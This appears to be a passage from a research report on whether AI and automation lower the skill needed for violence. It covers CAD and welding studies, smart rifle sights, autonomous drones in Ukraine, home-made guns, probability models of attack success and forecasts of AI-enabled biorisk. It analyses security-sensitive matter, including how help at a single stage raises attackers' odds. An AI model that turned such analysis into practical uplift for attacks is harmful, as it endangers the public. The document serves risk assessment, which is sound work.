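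Other tests also found that designs that look right are often wrong. *CADEngBench* (Singh, Dubey and Amador Herrera, 2026) asked eight somewhat older models to design 300 parts each. Of the 2,400 designs, 1,030 were valid solid objects, but 58% of those broke at least one stated engineering requirement, so 432 designs, or 18% of the total, met the brief. The models did worse at working out how two parts join and move together, and the best model got about one in six right. In *RealCADBench* (2026), which uses real parts from factory automation, nine models often missed fine details and put components in the wrong place in an assembly.

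These assembly results matter for integration, which Ben Ouagrham-Gormley considers a central obstacle in weapons programmes. A working device usually has several parts that must fit together, and in these tests the models were much worse at fitting parts together than at drawing them. But the models in *CADEngBench* are already old, and a single new release produced the improvement on drawings that Chen and colleagues measured, so assembly may not stay difficult for long.

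No study of this kind seems to measure uplift, meaning how much further a novice would get with AI than without it. The studies compare AI systems with one another or with a reference design. They have no control group of beginners working without AI, and most involve no metal cutting. The results do indicate which parts of a machinist's or designer's job software can do.

### Guidance while the hands are working

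Handwork is harder to coach than programming because the learner needs advice during the movement. *WeldAR* (Xu, Purnamasari and colleagues, 2026) describes a headset built into a welding helmet to give that advice. The system tracked the learner's welding torch and showed coloured signals whenever its speed, its distance from the metal or one of two angles went outside a target range.

They tested it on 24 adults with no training in welding. Everyone learned with the headset's guidance and also with instructional videos, and half started with each. In each half of the session a participant welded 28 practice lines and then six test lines with no guidance at all. People learning from video practised without feedback. The fair comparison is between the two groups in the first half, before anybody had tried the other method:

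| Measure | Practice, with guidance showing for the headset group | Test, with guidance off for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| All four combined | Headset group better (P < 0.001) | Headset group better (P = 0.032) |
| Angle to the metal surface | Headset group better (P < 0.001) | Headset group better (P = 0.007) |
| Speed | Headset group better (P < 0.001) | Headset group better (P = 0.031) |
| Distance from the metal | No clear difference | No clear difference |

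The table omits the fourth measure, the torch's angle along the line of the weld, because the paper doesn't compare the groups on it in the first half alone. Across both halves, results on this measure were better with the headset during practice, but not clearly better in the tests.

The practice results show that people weld more accurately while a display corrects them, as expected. Only the tests with the display off are evidence that learners had gained a skill they could use without it. The advantage remained in those tests, but the evidence for it is weaker. The paper gives a significance threshold of 0.0083 to correct for multiple comparisons. If its P values don't already include that correction, the angle to the surface is the only test result in the table that meets the threshold.

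Participants took the first test straight after practice. The group that began with the headset did just as well in its second test, after a break and a session with the videos, so the skill seems to have lasted at least about half an hour, although the group had welded another 28 practice lines in between. Nobody tested them days or weeks later, when a beginner might have lost much of the skill.

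Xu and colleagues also say that the group that began with video got worse when it lost the headset's support. This is misleading, because the group used the videos first and the headset second. Its weaker results came at the start, and some of its later improvement may have come from practice.

The study also covers only part of what a welder does. Xu and colleagues measured how the torch moved but not how strong the welds were. They had chosen and prepared the equipment, and an instructor watched every session. They used video in place of a live demonstration because they couldn't repeat one identically for each person, so the study doesn't show that the headset teaches as well as an instructor who corrects mistakes.

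Even so, *WeldAR* is better evidence for automated coaching of a manual skill than anything in the Active Site trial. This is probably because a chatbot relies on what a beginner reports, while the headset measured the learner's hand directly. The method requires someone to have already worked out what to measure and what the right values are. In welding, manufacturers had already published suitable ranges, so that part of the skill was explicit before the researchers started.

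The participants also picked up cues that the headset didn't measure. Twenty of the 24 mentioned using the sound of the weld, and some noticed vibration in the torch. Six said the display became a distraction once they were paying attention to such cues. This fits Polanyi's description of skilled people relying on small cues while attending to the whole. One participant complained that the headset showed that an angle was wrong but not how to correct it, which watching an expert's hands might have shown.

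### An expert at the other end of a camera

Guidance can also come from a person far away. Surgeons have studied this the most, because patients often need a procedure where nobody nearby has done it many times. In one randomised trial, *Evaluation of an augmented reality platform for austere surgical telementoring*, surgeons guided first responders through an emergency operation to open the airway, using training models in a simulated field setting. With one method the surgeon could only talk, while with the other the surgeon saw what the responder saw and drew instructions that appeared, through a headset, on the simulated patient. Responders scored higher with the drawn instructions. Because they had an expert's help with both methods, the trial measured how well they performed with guidance, not what they could do alone afterwards.

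*Augmented Reality in Real-time Telemedicine and Telementoring*, a review, describes a different trial that did measure learning, in which Vera and colleagues taught medical students to use surgical instruments. Some students saw the instructor's instruments superimposed live on their own screen, and others had a mentor beside them. The first group learned significantly faster and completed more attempts at a stitching task after the training. Perhaps the overlay worked better for this task because students could match the instructor's movements directly instead of translating them from words.

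Another review, *From the operating room to the cloud*, cites an analysis of 66 studies which found that remote mentoring was broadly as safe and effective as on-site mentoring. Most of the operations were on real patients, so the people being guided were usually trained surgeons learning a new technique. A complete beginner might not be able to follow the same advice. How much people learn from remote mentoring is less certain than how safe it is. *Evaluating the Role of Surgical Telementoring in the Acquisition of Surgical Skills*, a plan for a trial comparing remote and on-site mentoring, describes the data on educational outcomes as limited.

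Remote mentoring may also depend on earlier contact. In *Smart glasses-assisted telementoring in inguinal hernia repair*, the organisers made sure that every mentor had already taught the trainee in person. Collins's laser builders similarly relied on both telephone calls and visits. People who know how someone works can probably tell them more in fewer words. The hernia study had no pairs of strangers for comparison, though, so it can't show how much familiarity helped.

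A video link lets an expert guide the learner remotely, but the learner still needs an expert who is willing to help. This is a serious obstacle for somebody planning violence, and the expert may ask what the work is for. Software like *WeldAR* removes that obstacle only for skills that engineers can measure.

### Who makes guns at home?

Machining skill bears most directly on violence through firearms. The best-known official figures on home-made guns come from the US federal firearms bureau, the ATF, which traces recovered guns that police send it. The ATF counted 1,629 suspected home-made guns in 2017 and 19,273 in 2021, almost twelve times as many. The true increase is hard to know because home-made guns usually have no serial number, so police have had little reason to submit them for tracing. Some of the rise probably reflects police forces starting to do so.

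Much of the American increase involved kits of nearly finished parts that companies sold to the public. The manufacturers had already done the precise work, so the kits, like the bread machine, provided assistance rather than coaching. The figures are therefore good evidence that a convenient product spread quickly, but not that more people learned to make guns.

The counts also cover guns, not the people who made them. A person arrested with a home-made gun may have bought it from someone who assembles and sells many of them, so the buyer's background may be no evidence of who had the skill.

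Prosecutions after attacks provide more detail about individual makers, but there are few of them. The man who attacked a synagogue in Halle, Germany, in 2019 was a university dropout who had made several of his own guns, partly from designs others had posted online. He killed two people, but the guns failed repeatedly. The man who killed former Japanese prime minister Shinzo Abe in 2022 had built his own gun and had served about three years in Japan's navy. Neither was a trained gunsmith. Like Breivik's, these cases show that an amateur can make a weapon that kills, but not how often amateurs who try succeed.

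Chatbots can't explain either attack or the rise in American recoveries up to 2021, because all of these came before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Even without AI, kits and shared designs had already made home-made guns easier to get. The ATF's counts can't show whether AI has contributed since then, because they don't record how makers learned to build their guns.

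## Do automatic aiming and autonomous flight replace the marksman and the pilot?

Shooting accurately and flying a drone both depend on small corrections that people learn through practice and can't fully describe, so in Collins's terms both skills are largely somatic. Engineers have spent decades building machines that make these corrections, and armies have published tests of some of them. Others have been used on a far larger scale in the war in Ukraine, but most of the people reporting results are fighting the war or selling equipment to those who are.

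### Sights that calculate

To hit something far away, a shooter has to notice the target, decide whether to shoot, judge the distance, allow for the bullet's fall and the wind, and press the trigger without disturbing the aim. A computer-aided sight measures the distance and shows her where to aim, but it only assists her, because she still holds and fires the weapon. Some sights also take over the timing by delaying the shot until the weapon points at the right place.

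The arithmetic of aiming was never tacit, because physicists worked out how bullets fly long ago and armies printed the results in tables. Holding a rifle steady is a bodily skill, and most automatic sights leave it to the shooter.

The best independent evidence comes from the US Defense Department's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), which oversees the armed services' tests of new equipment. The Army has recently begun issuing a new infantry rifle and light machine gun, both with a computer-aided sight. In an October 2023 demonstration, soldiers rated the sight's usability as "below average/failing", according to DOT&E's *Next Generation Squad Weapons (NGSW) Weapons and Ammunition (W&A)*. The rifle with the sight attached also had a low probability of completing a 72-hour mission without a critical failure, though that result doesn't show whether the rifle or the sight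 was the cause.

The Army made technical changes and held a larger assessment, with mock battles and live firing, at Fort Campbell, Kentucky, in October 2024. The U.S. Army's *Revolutionizing operational testing* shows an infantryman from the 101st Airborne Division engaging a target there at roughly 800 metres. DOT&E reported afterwards that individual soldiers consistently passed their marksmanship qualification with the new weapons and could engage targets at extended distances. Soldiers still complained about the sight's ergonomics, and most of the machine guns fitted with it failed to keep their zero, the alignment between where the sight points and where the bullets land. If that alignment shifts, the bullet lands in the wrong place even when the sight's calculation is correct, and someone has to notice and correct the error.

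These results don't show whether the sight makes up for a lack of skill. DOT&E's public summary contains no hit rates, no comparison with an ordinary sight and no breakdown by how well soldiers shot beforehand. The Army also introduced the sight, the guns and the ammunition together, which makes it hard to credit any improvement to the sight alone. In the U.S. Army's *US Army Marksmanship Unit prepares Soldiers with new weapons system*, instructors describe a course that still starts with marksmanship fundamentals and adds the advanced features later.

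The Army's planned goggles did get a side-by-side test with soldiers' usual equipment. They were meant to lay information over a soldier's view and show what the weapon's sight was pointing at, partly to improve marksmanship. In mid-2022 an infantry company carried out two 72-hour missions with the goggles and one with its usual equipment, and fired on three ranges, by day and by night, with each. According to DOT&E's *Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS)*, the company was more successful in its missions with the usual equipment. On the range where soldiers worked in pairs, they hit fewer targets with the goggles and took longer to engage them. Most soldiers reported at least one physical symptom, such as headache, nausea or eyestrain.

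Some of the gap may reflect unfamiliarity, since the soldiers presumably had far more practice with their old equipment. But the Army cancelled the last planned assessment in 2025 and, as DOT&E reported, does not intend to field any version. It had spent nearly $2 billion by then, according to *US Army will mothball 10,000 sets of clunky IVAS goggles, report reveals* (Seck, 2026). A wearable display can evidently make trained people worse at a task they already do well, so the welding headset, which helped beginners who had no habits to disturb, may not help experienced welders.

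### What novices did at the makers' events

Manufacturers report much better results, and they are the main source of figures on untrained shooters. In 2014 the US Army confirmed that it was testing a rifle whose sight tracked the target and controlled the moment of firing, according to The Independent's *US Army tests 'smart rifles' that turn ordinary soldiers into 'extraordinary marksmen'*. A reporter who had tried the rifle wrote that about 70 reporters and novice shooters had fired at a target roughly 1,000 yards away and only "one or two" had missed, a success rate of about 97% or better. But the manufacturer's chief executive, quoted by The Washington Times (2014), put first-shot success at about 70%. The event was probably much easier than ordinary use, because staff were on hand and everybody knew the target was there.

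The chief executive compared his 70% with 20% to 30% for the first shots of military snipers, who he said reached about 70% on their second. If he was right, the rifle's advantage over an expert was largely in the first shot. He also told Fox News that the military would compare typical troops using the new rifle with expert marksmen using traditional ones, and that the rifle was for people who lacked the experts' training.

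That is the comparison needed to measure deskilling. StrategyPage (2015), a military news site, later reported that soldiers with standard rifle training hit with their first shot 90% of the time in the Army's initial tests, although the shooter still had to estimate the wind. The Army doesn't seem to have published those results, so outsiders can't check the distances, the number of shots or how the experts did.

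The company also staged a contest in December 2015 between a novice and a world champion. According to Design World, the novice, who had trained for four and a half hours, hit with every shot, while the champion, using ordinary Army rifles, hit with 58.6%. One novice at an event run by the manufacturer is weak evidence about beginners in general, but a gap that wide would be surprising if the company's rifle contributed little.

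Newer sights help soldiers shoot at small drones. In Forces News' *New intelligent sighting system lets British forces SMASH aerial drones*, a Royal Air Force officer puts the chance of a first-round hit at up to 80% "in the hands of a trained user", compared with zero for a conventional sight. The zero is presumably an impression rather than a measured rate. Army Recognition describes a Dutch trial in which the group shot down all the target drones, although most of the soldiers had first seen such a sight that morning. The article repeats the maker's slogans and doesn't state how many shots each drone took. As soldiers, the participants also had much more experience with rifles than with the sight.

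In these drone trials, the sight seems to have let people make shots that even good marksmen rarely make, which isn't quite the same as replacing an expert. The claim that the older long-range rifles can replace much of a marksman's training is plausible, but almost all the support for it comes from the seller. It also concerns long shots that require a lot of calculation, and most shootings of civilians happen at much closer range.

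In January 2025 OpenAI cut off an engineer who had used ChatGPT to operate a motorised rifle by voice (Tangermann, *OpenAI Cuts Off Engineer Who Created ChatGPT-Powered Robotic Sentry Rifle*). However, he had needed considerable skill to build the machine.

### Five parts of a pilot's job

"Flying a drone" covers several tasks, and software has taken them over at very different speeds.

| Task | What software can do | What usually remains for a person |
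|---|---|---|
| Stabilising | Keep the aircraft balanced, and on many models hold it still in the air | Little, except on fast aircraft that leave the tilt to the pilot |
| Navigating | Follow a planned route and correct it on the way | Choosing the route and reacting to surprises |
| Finding | Pick out possible targets in the video | Deciding where to look |
| Identifying | Sort objects into broad types | Judging whether this particular object is the right one |
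| Final approach | Steer to a chosen target | Choosing it, and deciding whether to go ahead |

Stabilising the aircraft was the first of these skills to be automated successfully. A small aircraft with four rotors would tip over almost at once without constant correction, and nobody reacts fast enough to do it by hand. The software that does it resembles the robot Collins imagined, which could ride a bicycle by formula because it reacted quickly. A beginner can therefore fly an ordinary camera drone on the first day. First-person-view (FPV) pilots, who fly fast drones by watching video from the aircraft's nose, have a harder job because the aircraft doesn't level itself when they let go of the controls.

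Identifying the target is the least settled task. A program that labels a shape as a vehicle is useful, but it hasn't determined whose vehicle it is or who is inside. People usually answer such questions from context, using what Collins called collective knowledge. An army needs somebody to answer them if it wants to avoid killing its own side or civilians, while an attacker who doesn't care whom he hits has less use for that part of the skill.

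### Racing the champions

Drone racing offers the clearest measurement of machine piloting, because everybody flies the same course and the fastest wins. In 2023 a team at the University of Zurich, working with Intel, described in *Nature* an autonomous drone called Swift that raced three human champions on an indoor course of seven gates. The humans had a week to practise on the course. Swift learned mostly in simulation, which the team then adjusted using recordings of real flights.

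Swift won 15 of the 25 races and set the fastest time by about half a second. If the two sides had been evenly matched, Swift would still have won 15 or more races about one time in five. The wins alone are therefore stronger evidence that Swift was as good as the champions than that it was better. Four of its ten losses followed a collision with the opponent, two followed a collision with a gate, and in the other four it was slower.

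Part of Swift's advantage was reaction time. The researchers put its delay between sensing and acting at about 40 milliseconds, compared with about 220 for expert humans. Polanyi's skilled performers rely on cues they can't list, and a machine can sometimes do without those cues if it reacts five times as fast. But human pilots could recover from a crash and carry on, which the team hadn't trained Swift to do. The researchers also cautioned that Swift might do worse in surroundings unlike those it had trained for.

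The second test was closer to a real competition. In April 2025 a team from Delft University of Technology beat 13 other autonomous entrants at a championship in Abu Dhabi, then won a knockout contest against human pilots, including three former champions of an international racing league. The Delft drone had a single forward-facing camera and reached almost 96 kilometres an hour. Someone else organised the event, so the team couldn't arrange the course to suit its drone.

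A race leaves out most of what makes a mission difficult, because every pilot knows in advance where the gates are and doesn't have to identify them. Both results are strong evidence that software can match the best people at stabilising, following a known route and flying fast and precisely, but they tell us little about finding and identifying targets.

The skill also moved to the specialists who spent years building these autonomous pilots, much as Ginkgo's staff had to write protocols before GPT-5 could run experiments. Unlike a champion pilot's reflexes, a trained program can be copied as easily as a program for a machine tool.

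### Three months to become a beginner

Ukraine has more recent experience training drone pilots than almost any other country. An analyst who supports pilot training in a Ukrainian National Guard unit says in *Of fiber-optics and FPVs* (Gosselin-Malo, 2025) that it takes at least three months to train a complete novice to beginner level. Recruits without a background in radio, engineering or a similar field are harder to train. The unit was short of pilots, but its shortage of motivated people was even greater.

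He considers engineering knowledge as important as piloting. A pilot at the front has to understand how the whole system works, repair it when something goes wrong, and get a crashed drone back into the air. His unit also collects information about failed flights and passes on the lessons, which is the kind of organisational know-how Ben Ouagrham-Gormley emphasises. Someone flying alone at home would have none of this know-how.

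He is describing one unit's training for wartime service, so his figure of three months is better read as the time it takes to train a pilot whom a unit can send to the front than as the time an individual needs to fly an FPV drone at all. Hobbyists learn in their spare time, and flying in a war zone is harder than flying over a field.

### How much does terminal guidance add?

Terminal guidance automatically steers a drone or missile over the last stretch to its target. In principle, it relieves the pilot of the part that demands the steadiest hands. The most often repeated estimate of its value comes from Kateryna Bondar's March 2025 report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. She wrote that terminal guidance raises the share of drones that hit their targets from between 10% and 20% to between 70% and 80%. Her account drew on people in Ukraine's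 military and drone industry, not on a trial in which the same pilots flew with and without the guidance.

On those figures, a drone with guidance is between 3.5 and 8 times as likely to succeed, but the gain depends heavily on the success rate without guidance. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds, of the Royal United Services Institute in London, estimated in early 2025 that 60% to 80% of Ukrainian FPV drones failed to reach their targets, depending on the part of the front and the operator's skill. If guidance raised the share that reached their targets from 20–40% to 70–80%, the gain would be roughly two- to fourfold, though reaching a target is not quite the same as hitting it.

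Jakub Jajcay, who served as a foreign volunteer in a Ukrainian drone team, wrote in 2025 that 43% of his team's flights hit the intended target. When he also counted requests the team had turned down, for example because of the weather, the figure fell to between 20% and 30%. A manufacturer could make the same guidance system look up to about twice as useful by comparing it with the lower figure instead of 43%.

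Even if researchers measured the gain accurately, they wouldn't know how much skill the guidance had replaced. Some flights fail because the pilot steers badly, but others fail because the drone's video breaks up near the ground and no pilot could have steered. Guidance that overcomes the loss of video helps experts and beginners alike. To find out how much training it replaces, researchers would need to give it to both groups and see whether the gap between them shrinks. No such comparison appears to be public, although Watling and Reynolds's remark about operators' skill suggests that there was a gap.

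The people making the claims also have interests. In October 2026 the Ukrainian news site LB.ua interviewed the communications director of a company that develops drone autonomy, under the title *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* ("The development can no longer be stopped"). The photograph in Kakissis's 2026 report for the American broadcaster NPR, *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war*, shows an operator flying the same company's aircraft at a test site. Soldiers' accounts are less commercial but no more systematic. Мартищенко's October 2026 report for Radio Svoboda, *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»*, quotes somebody who was delighted that AI could spot a target from a kilometre away, before the pilot had seen it.

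LB.ua's introduction also describes a case from July 2026 in which a Russian drone killed three people at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. Analysis of the wreckage showed that the drone had chosen its target itself. This is evidence that a machine can select a target, but not that it selects well.

### Why five aircraft still need a crew

Ukraine is automating mainly because it is short of people. Livingstone (2026), in *‘We don’t have infantry’*, describes front-line units operating at 50% to 60% of their authorised strength, and some at 30%. In some sectors at most 12 fighters hold 5 to 10 kilometres of front, and machines and the "skeleton crews" that control them do much of the remaining work. Mukhina (2026), in *One pilot, five bombers*, reported in August that one Ukrainian unit had put five bomber drones under a single operator because it was short of personnel.

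Researchers who study how people supervise robots have a simple way of estimating how many machines one person can manage, which they call fan-out. Suppose that a machine can look after itself for N minutes and then needs I minutes of attention. Then

fan-out = N / I + 1

If each aircraft flies unattended for four minutes and then needs one minute of the operator's time, she can manage five. If each needs two minutes, she can manage only three. Reliable automation lets aircraft fly unattended for longer, and simple controls reduce the time each one needs from her, so software can multiply the number of aircraft without changing who is qualified to supervise them.

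The formula gives an upper limit because it assumes that the aircraft need help one after another. If two need help at once, one has to wait. Mary Cummings, an American engineer and former fighter pilot, and her colleagues found that accounting for this waiting lowers the number of aircraft that one person can realistically control. An operator with five aircraft also has to remember what each is doing, so she may need more experience than somebody flying one. Having one person control several aircraft reduces the number of pilots needed, but it doesn't necessarily let beginners do the work.

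Even a drone that steers itself perfectly for the last stretch still needs people to carry, prepare, launch, maintain and repair it, and somebody to decide where it should go. This work is integration, and the trainer's account suggests that it makes up a good part of what an FPV pilot has to know.

Reporting from autumn 2026 consistently describes AI as taking over part of the drone operator's job, not all of it. In September, UNN's *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* (2026) described AI that helps drones navigate, recognise targets and correct their route, but concluded that the technology can't yet fully replace the operator. Later that month, 24 Kanal's *Автономність без контролю* ("Autonomy without control", 2026) described people as still decisive while warning of a gradual move to full autonomy. It quoted Robert Brovdi, the commander of Ukraine's drone forces, on the danger of losing control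 of such systems. Radio Svoboda's October headline, which translates as "Found it, hit it. Now without an operator", is consistent with both reports because it covers only finding and hitting the target, which a drone can do without an operator's help on a flight that a crew has planned and launched.

As of autumn 2026, automatic aiming and autonomous flight have not replaced the marksman and the pilot, but that may not last. Software that once balanced the aircraft can now also recognise targets. Kakissis reports that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, has warned that AI could be leading battlefield decisions by 2027, though a wartime leader has reasons to stress the danger.

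### What armed groups have flown so far

Drone attacks spread outside regular armies without much of this newer automation. Armed groups generally had no drones in the early 1990s, but Aum Shinrikyo was an exception. The cult obtained remote-controlled helicopters for an attack but crashed them in tests. Keeping a model helicopter in the air took considerable skill at the time.

In a 2020 article, Håvard Haugstvedt and Jan Otto Jacobsen counted 440 cases of armed groups using weaponised drones, starting with Aum's attempt in 1994. The great majority had happened since 2016, when the Islamic State group began using such drones regularly in Iraq and Syria. Its members mostly flew small hobby drones, which balanced themselves but needed a person to steer them. According to the Institute for Economics and Peace, which publishes the Global Peace Index, the number of non-state armed groups that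 carried out at least one drone attack in a year rose from 6 in 2018 to 91 in 2023.

By 2023, terminal guidance that recognises its own target was still rare on small drones, so it can't explain most of that rise. Cheap self-balancing aircraft, ordinary piloting and examples to copy are a more likely explanation. There are exceptions, such as the Houthi movement in Yemen, which has sent drones over long distances on preset routes, but it had a state sponsor, so its record is poor evidence of what an unaided group could do. A group that attacked once also counts the same as one that attacked every week, and the count may have risen partly because journalists and monitors had started to look for drones.

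The growth supports both sides of the argument about skill. Automatic stabilising reduced the skill needed to fly, and many more groups took up flying within a few years. But human piloting was still worth learning. In 2025 Intelligence Online, a specialist news service, reported that Ukrainian investigators were looking into whether members of Latin American drug cartels had joined foreign volunteer units to learn to fly FPV drones. If they had, some criminals thought training in person was worth going to war for, much as Collins's laser builders needed personal contact.

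Conflict data can't show whether this is changing. The Armed Conflict Location and Event Data project, one of the main sources for such counts, puts attacks by remotely piloted drones, self-guiding drones and ordinary aircraft in the same category. Someone would have to examine the wreckage, as in Zaporizhzhia, to learn whether a person had been flying the drone.

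## If a skill becomes easier, who becomes able to attack?

Making a skill easier leads to more attacks only if people who want to attack were short of that skill. A simple formula separates the questions. Write N for the number of people willing to carry out some kind of attack, a for the share of them who are able to try, and s for the chance that a try succeeds. Then

expected successes = N × a × s

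Someone is able to try if they have enough money, materials, privacy and know-how to make a serious start. To use invented numbers, if 1,000 people were willing, one in a hundred of them were able to try (a), and one try in ten succeeded (s), the formula would give one expected success. Doubling any of the three terms doubles the result, but in this example s can rise at most tenfold and a at most a hundredfold.

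Coaching probably mostly raises a, because people who didn't know where to begin now do. It also raises s when the obstacle is something an adviser can explain. Assistance mainly raises s by taking over a hard step. Delegation could raise both, since people with no dexterity can try, though it may involve a supplier who can refuse. Software that lets one operator fly several drones doesn't directly change any of the three terms, but it can make each attempt larger.

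N isn't fixed either. Someone who would never spend two years learning a technique might act if learning it took a weekend. Chatbots could also affect motives. In DW's *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026), Emily Klein of Moonshot, an organisation that works against online threats, says AI can move people towards violence faster by validating their grievances. But she says there isn't necessarily evidence that AI is creating more terrorists.

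Official figures give a rough idea of s for ordinary attacks. *EU warns of a chilling new terror menace 25 years after 9/11* (Cook, 2026) reports that ten EU countries recorded 45 terrorist attacks in 2025, which killed six people. About half of the attacks failed or were foiled. If half of all attempts already succeed, more skill could at most double the successes, and police were responsible for some of the failures. A larger increase in harm would require more people to try, or the same people to attempt something worse. The formula leaves out the second possibility because it counts every success equally.

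### Five stages

For a project with several stages, s is a product, as in the earlier four-stage example. The table gives some results for five independent stages.

| Chance of success at each stage | Chance of finishing |
|---|---|
| 0.5 at all five | 3.1% |
| 0.5 at four, 0.9 at one | 5.6% |
| 0.5 at four, certain at one | 6.3% |
| 0.8 at all five | 33% |

Help with a single stage matters far more if that stage was much harder than the rest. If the chance of success was 5% at one stage and 50% at each of the other four, the person would finish 0.3% of the time. A machine that always succeeded at the hard stage would raise that twentyfold, to 6.3%.

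In practice, the stages aren't independent, partly because the same person attempts them all. Suppose half of the people have a 0.8 chance at each of five stages and the other half have 0.2. The average at each stage is still 0.5, but 16% of people finish instead of 3%, and nearly all of them come from the more capable half. The few successes in the Active Site trial were clustered in a similar way. Dependence can also reduce the chance of finishing, as in some state programmes where a mistake at one stage ruined the next.

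Retrying matters even more. A person who gets three tries at each stage, with a 0.5 chance each time, passes a stage 87.5% of the time and finishes the project 51% of the time. If she can only repeat the whole project, three tries give her about a 9% chance of finishing. Retrying a single stage requires knowing at once that it has failed, which beginners in a laboratory often don't. An adviser that only recognised failures reliably could therefore greatly improve a beginner's chance of finishing.

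Each new try also uses time and materials and may attract attention. If every try carried a 10% chance of ending the project through discovery, the chance of completing every stage with three tries at each would be 23% instead of 51%.

### What forecasters made of the laboratory trial

Before anyone knew the results of the Active Site trial, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, asked 77 people to forecast them. They were 30 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report these median forecasts for the share of beginners who would complete the three core tasks:

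| | Internet only | AI and internet |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists overestimated how well beginners would do without AI by a factor of more than four. That fits Collins's observation that experts often don't realise what a newcomer lacks. But there were only 17 virologists, so the gap between them and the others could be chance.

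The institute also asked forecasters how likely it was that people would cause, through an attack or a laboratory accident, a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did a trillion dollars of damage. The median answer was 0.3%, and the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%. After learning the trial's results, 65 of the forecasters answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it, and the median fell to 0.2%.

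The forecasters then imagined a repeat of the trial with newer AI. If 25% of the AI group and 5% of the internet group succeeded, their median estimate of the outbreak risk was 0.7%. If half of the participants succeeded, it was 1.3%.

The forecasters answered roughly as if a third of the original risk came from people whose chances rise in step with those of the trial's beginners, and the rest from accidents, trained scientists and states. If such people accounted for 0.1 percentage points of the original 0.3%, a fivefold rise in the beginners' chances would bring the total to 0.7%, exactly the median answer, and a tenfold rise would bring it to 1.2%, close to the 1.3% the forecasters gave. This is a loose reading, because a median combines people who may have reasoned quite differently.

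The forecasters expected 7% of an AI group to succeed in a repeat of the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. Parry and colleagues point out that AI's scores on written tests have exceeded most forecasts, so those numbers may be too low. But the same forecasters greatly overestimated how much AI would help in the 2025 trial, so it is hard to tell whether their new forecasts are too low or too high.

An earlier paper, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, surveyed 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters on a similar question. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI reached several milestones, including matching a top team of virologists on a written troubleshooting test. The two surveys differ in too many ways for a strict comparison, but milestones of this kind raised the experts' estimate fivefold,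 while a fivefold gain at the bench raised the later group's estimate only about twofold. Written tests predicted the trial's results poorly, so the smaller adjustment seems better calibrated.

### Who gains most

Those who worry most about untrained individuals start from how many there are. If one person in a million were willing to attempt mass murder, a country of 100 million would have 100 such people, but the expected number among its 100,000 scientists with a relevant doctorate would be 0.1. The untrained would then pose the greater danger unless a scientist was a thousand times more likely to succeed. Scientists might well have that advantage today, but they might lose it if machines took over the skilled work.

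The forum post *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II* argues that bioterrorism has been rare mostly because the technology was out of reach, and that many people and groups would be motivated to cause a catastrophe if the technology were widely available. The Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology* concludes that AI lowers the informational barriers that slowed inexperienced people, while physical obstacles remain but are weakening.

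The weak point in this view is N. Few people have tried biological attacks, and we can't tell from the record whether few were able to or few wanted to. People have also made this kind of prediction before. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity*, a 2014 critique, quotes a 2003 article that called the home molecular laboratory "not far off" and a 2008 article that described a future in which practically anybody of average intelligence could create new organisms in a garage. No wave of garage attacks followed. But those predictions were about cheaper tools, not a patient adviser or a capable robot, so their failure is only mild evidence against the current ones.

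Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, modelled the contest between a few strong actors and many weak ones. They assumed that weak actors vastly outnumber strong ones and that stronger actors do better at each step. If an event did occur, the likely culprit was a strong actor, despite the numbers. As the number of necessary steps fell, however, weak actors quickly overtook strong ones. A simplified version with invented figures shows why. Compare one strong actor, with a 0.9 chance at every stage, and 1,000 weak actors with a 0.2 chance each:

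| Stages needed | Expected successes, one strong actor | Expected successes, 1,000 weak actors |
|---|---|---|
| Five | 0.59 | 0.32 |
| Four | 0.66 | 1.6 |
| Three | 0.73 | 8 |

Removing a single stage reverses the answer. Delegating a whole stage to a machine or a service can remove it, so the number of stages people must still do themselves may matter more than how well a chatbot coaches any of them. This result depends on the stages being about equally hard. Montague (2023) notes that Sandberg and Nelson accepted that one much harder stage might overturn their conclusion about who is most dangerous.

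People with some training may gain more from help than complete beginners or experts. Suppose someone has an 80% chance of success at each of four stages and a 20% chance at the fifth. Help that raises the fifth to 80% increases her chance of finishing from 8% to 33%. For a complete beginner with a 20% chance at every stage, the same help raises it from 0.03% to 0.13%. The risk ratio is four in both cases, but only the first person becomes a realistic danger. The undergraduates in the Active Site trial may already have been partway between beginner and expert.

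Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and Cassidy Nelson, who co-wrote the 2020 model, think AI companies focus too much on a lone terrorist with a virus. In a passage quoted in Mauroni's *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, they say this leaves states and terrorist groups "dangerously under-examined". States already employ specialists, so they start with a high chance of success at each stage and have proportionally less to gain. Raising a 0.9 chance to 0.95 at each of five stages improves the overall chance only from 59% to 77%. But a state might also use AI to run a secret programme with fewer people, which the formula doesn't account for.

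Organised groups often have money, materials and members who are willing to practise, so missing information may be what holds them back. They can also lose skill when their experts die. Broekaert and Clarke, in *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, describe how the quality of the Islamic State group's weapons fell towards the end of the battle for Mosul in 2017, mainly because so many of its skilled engineers had died. An AI adviser could replace some of that lost knowledge. Broekaert and Clarke expect AI to make the worst scenarios more severe and the likelier ones only moderately so, but warn that small gains in efficiency can add up.

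The best evidence on a group comes from Cambridge researcher Antonia Juelich's interviews in 2025 and 2026 with former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist movement. She found that AI had become part of the group's routine operations, according to the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026). One former fighter told her, "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy." HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports that interviewees credited AI with better weapons and planning, but that the study doesn't measure how much difference it made. Fighters who adopt a new tool while gaining experience can easily credit the tool with what experience taught them.

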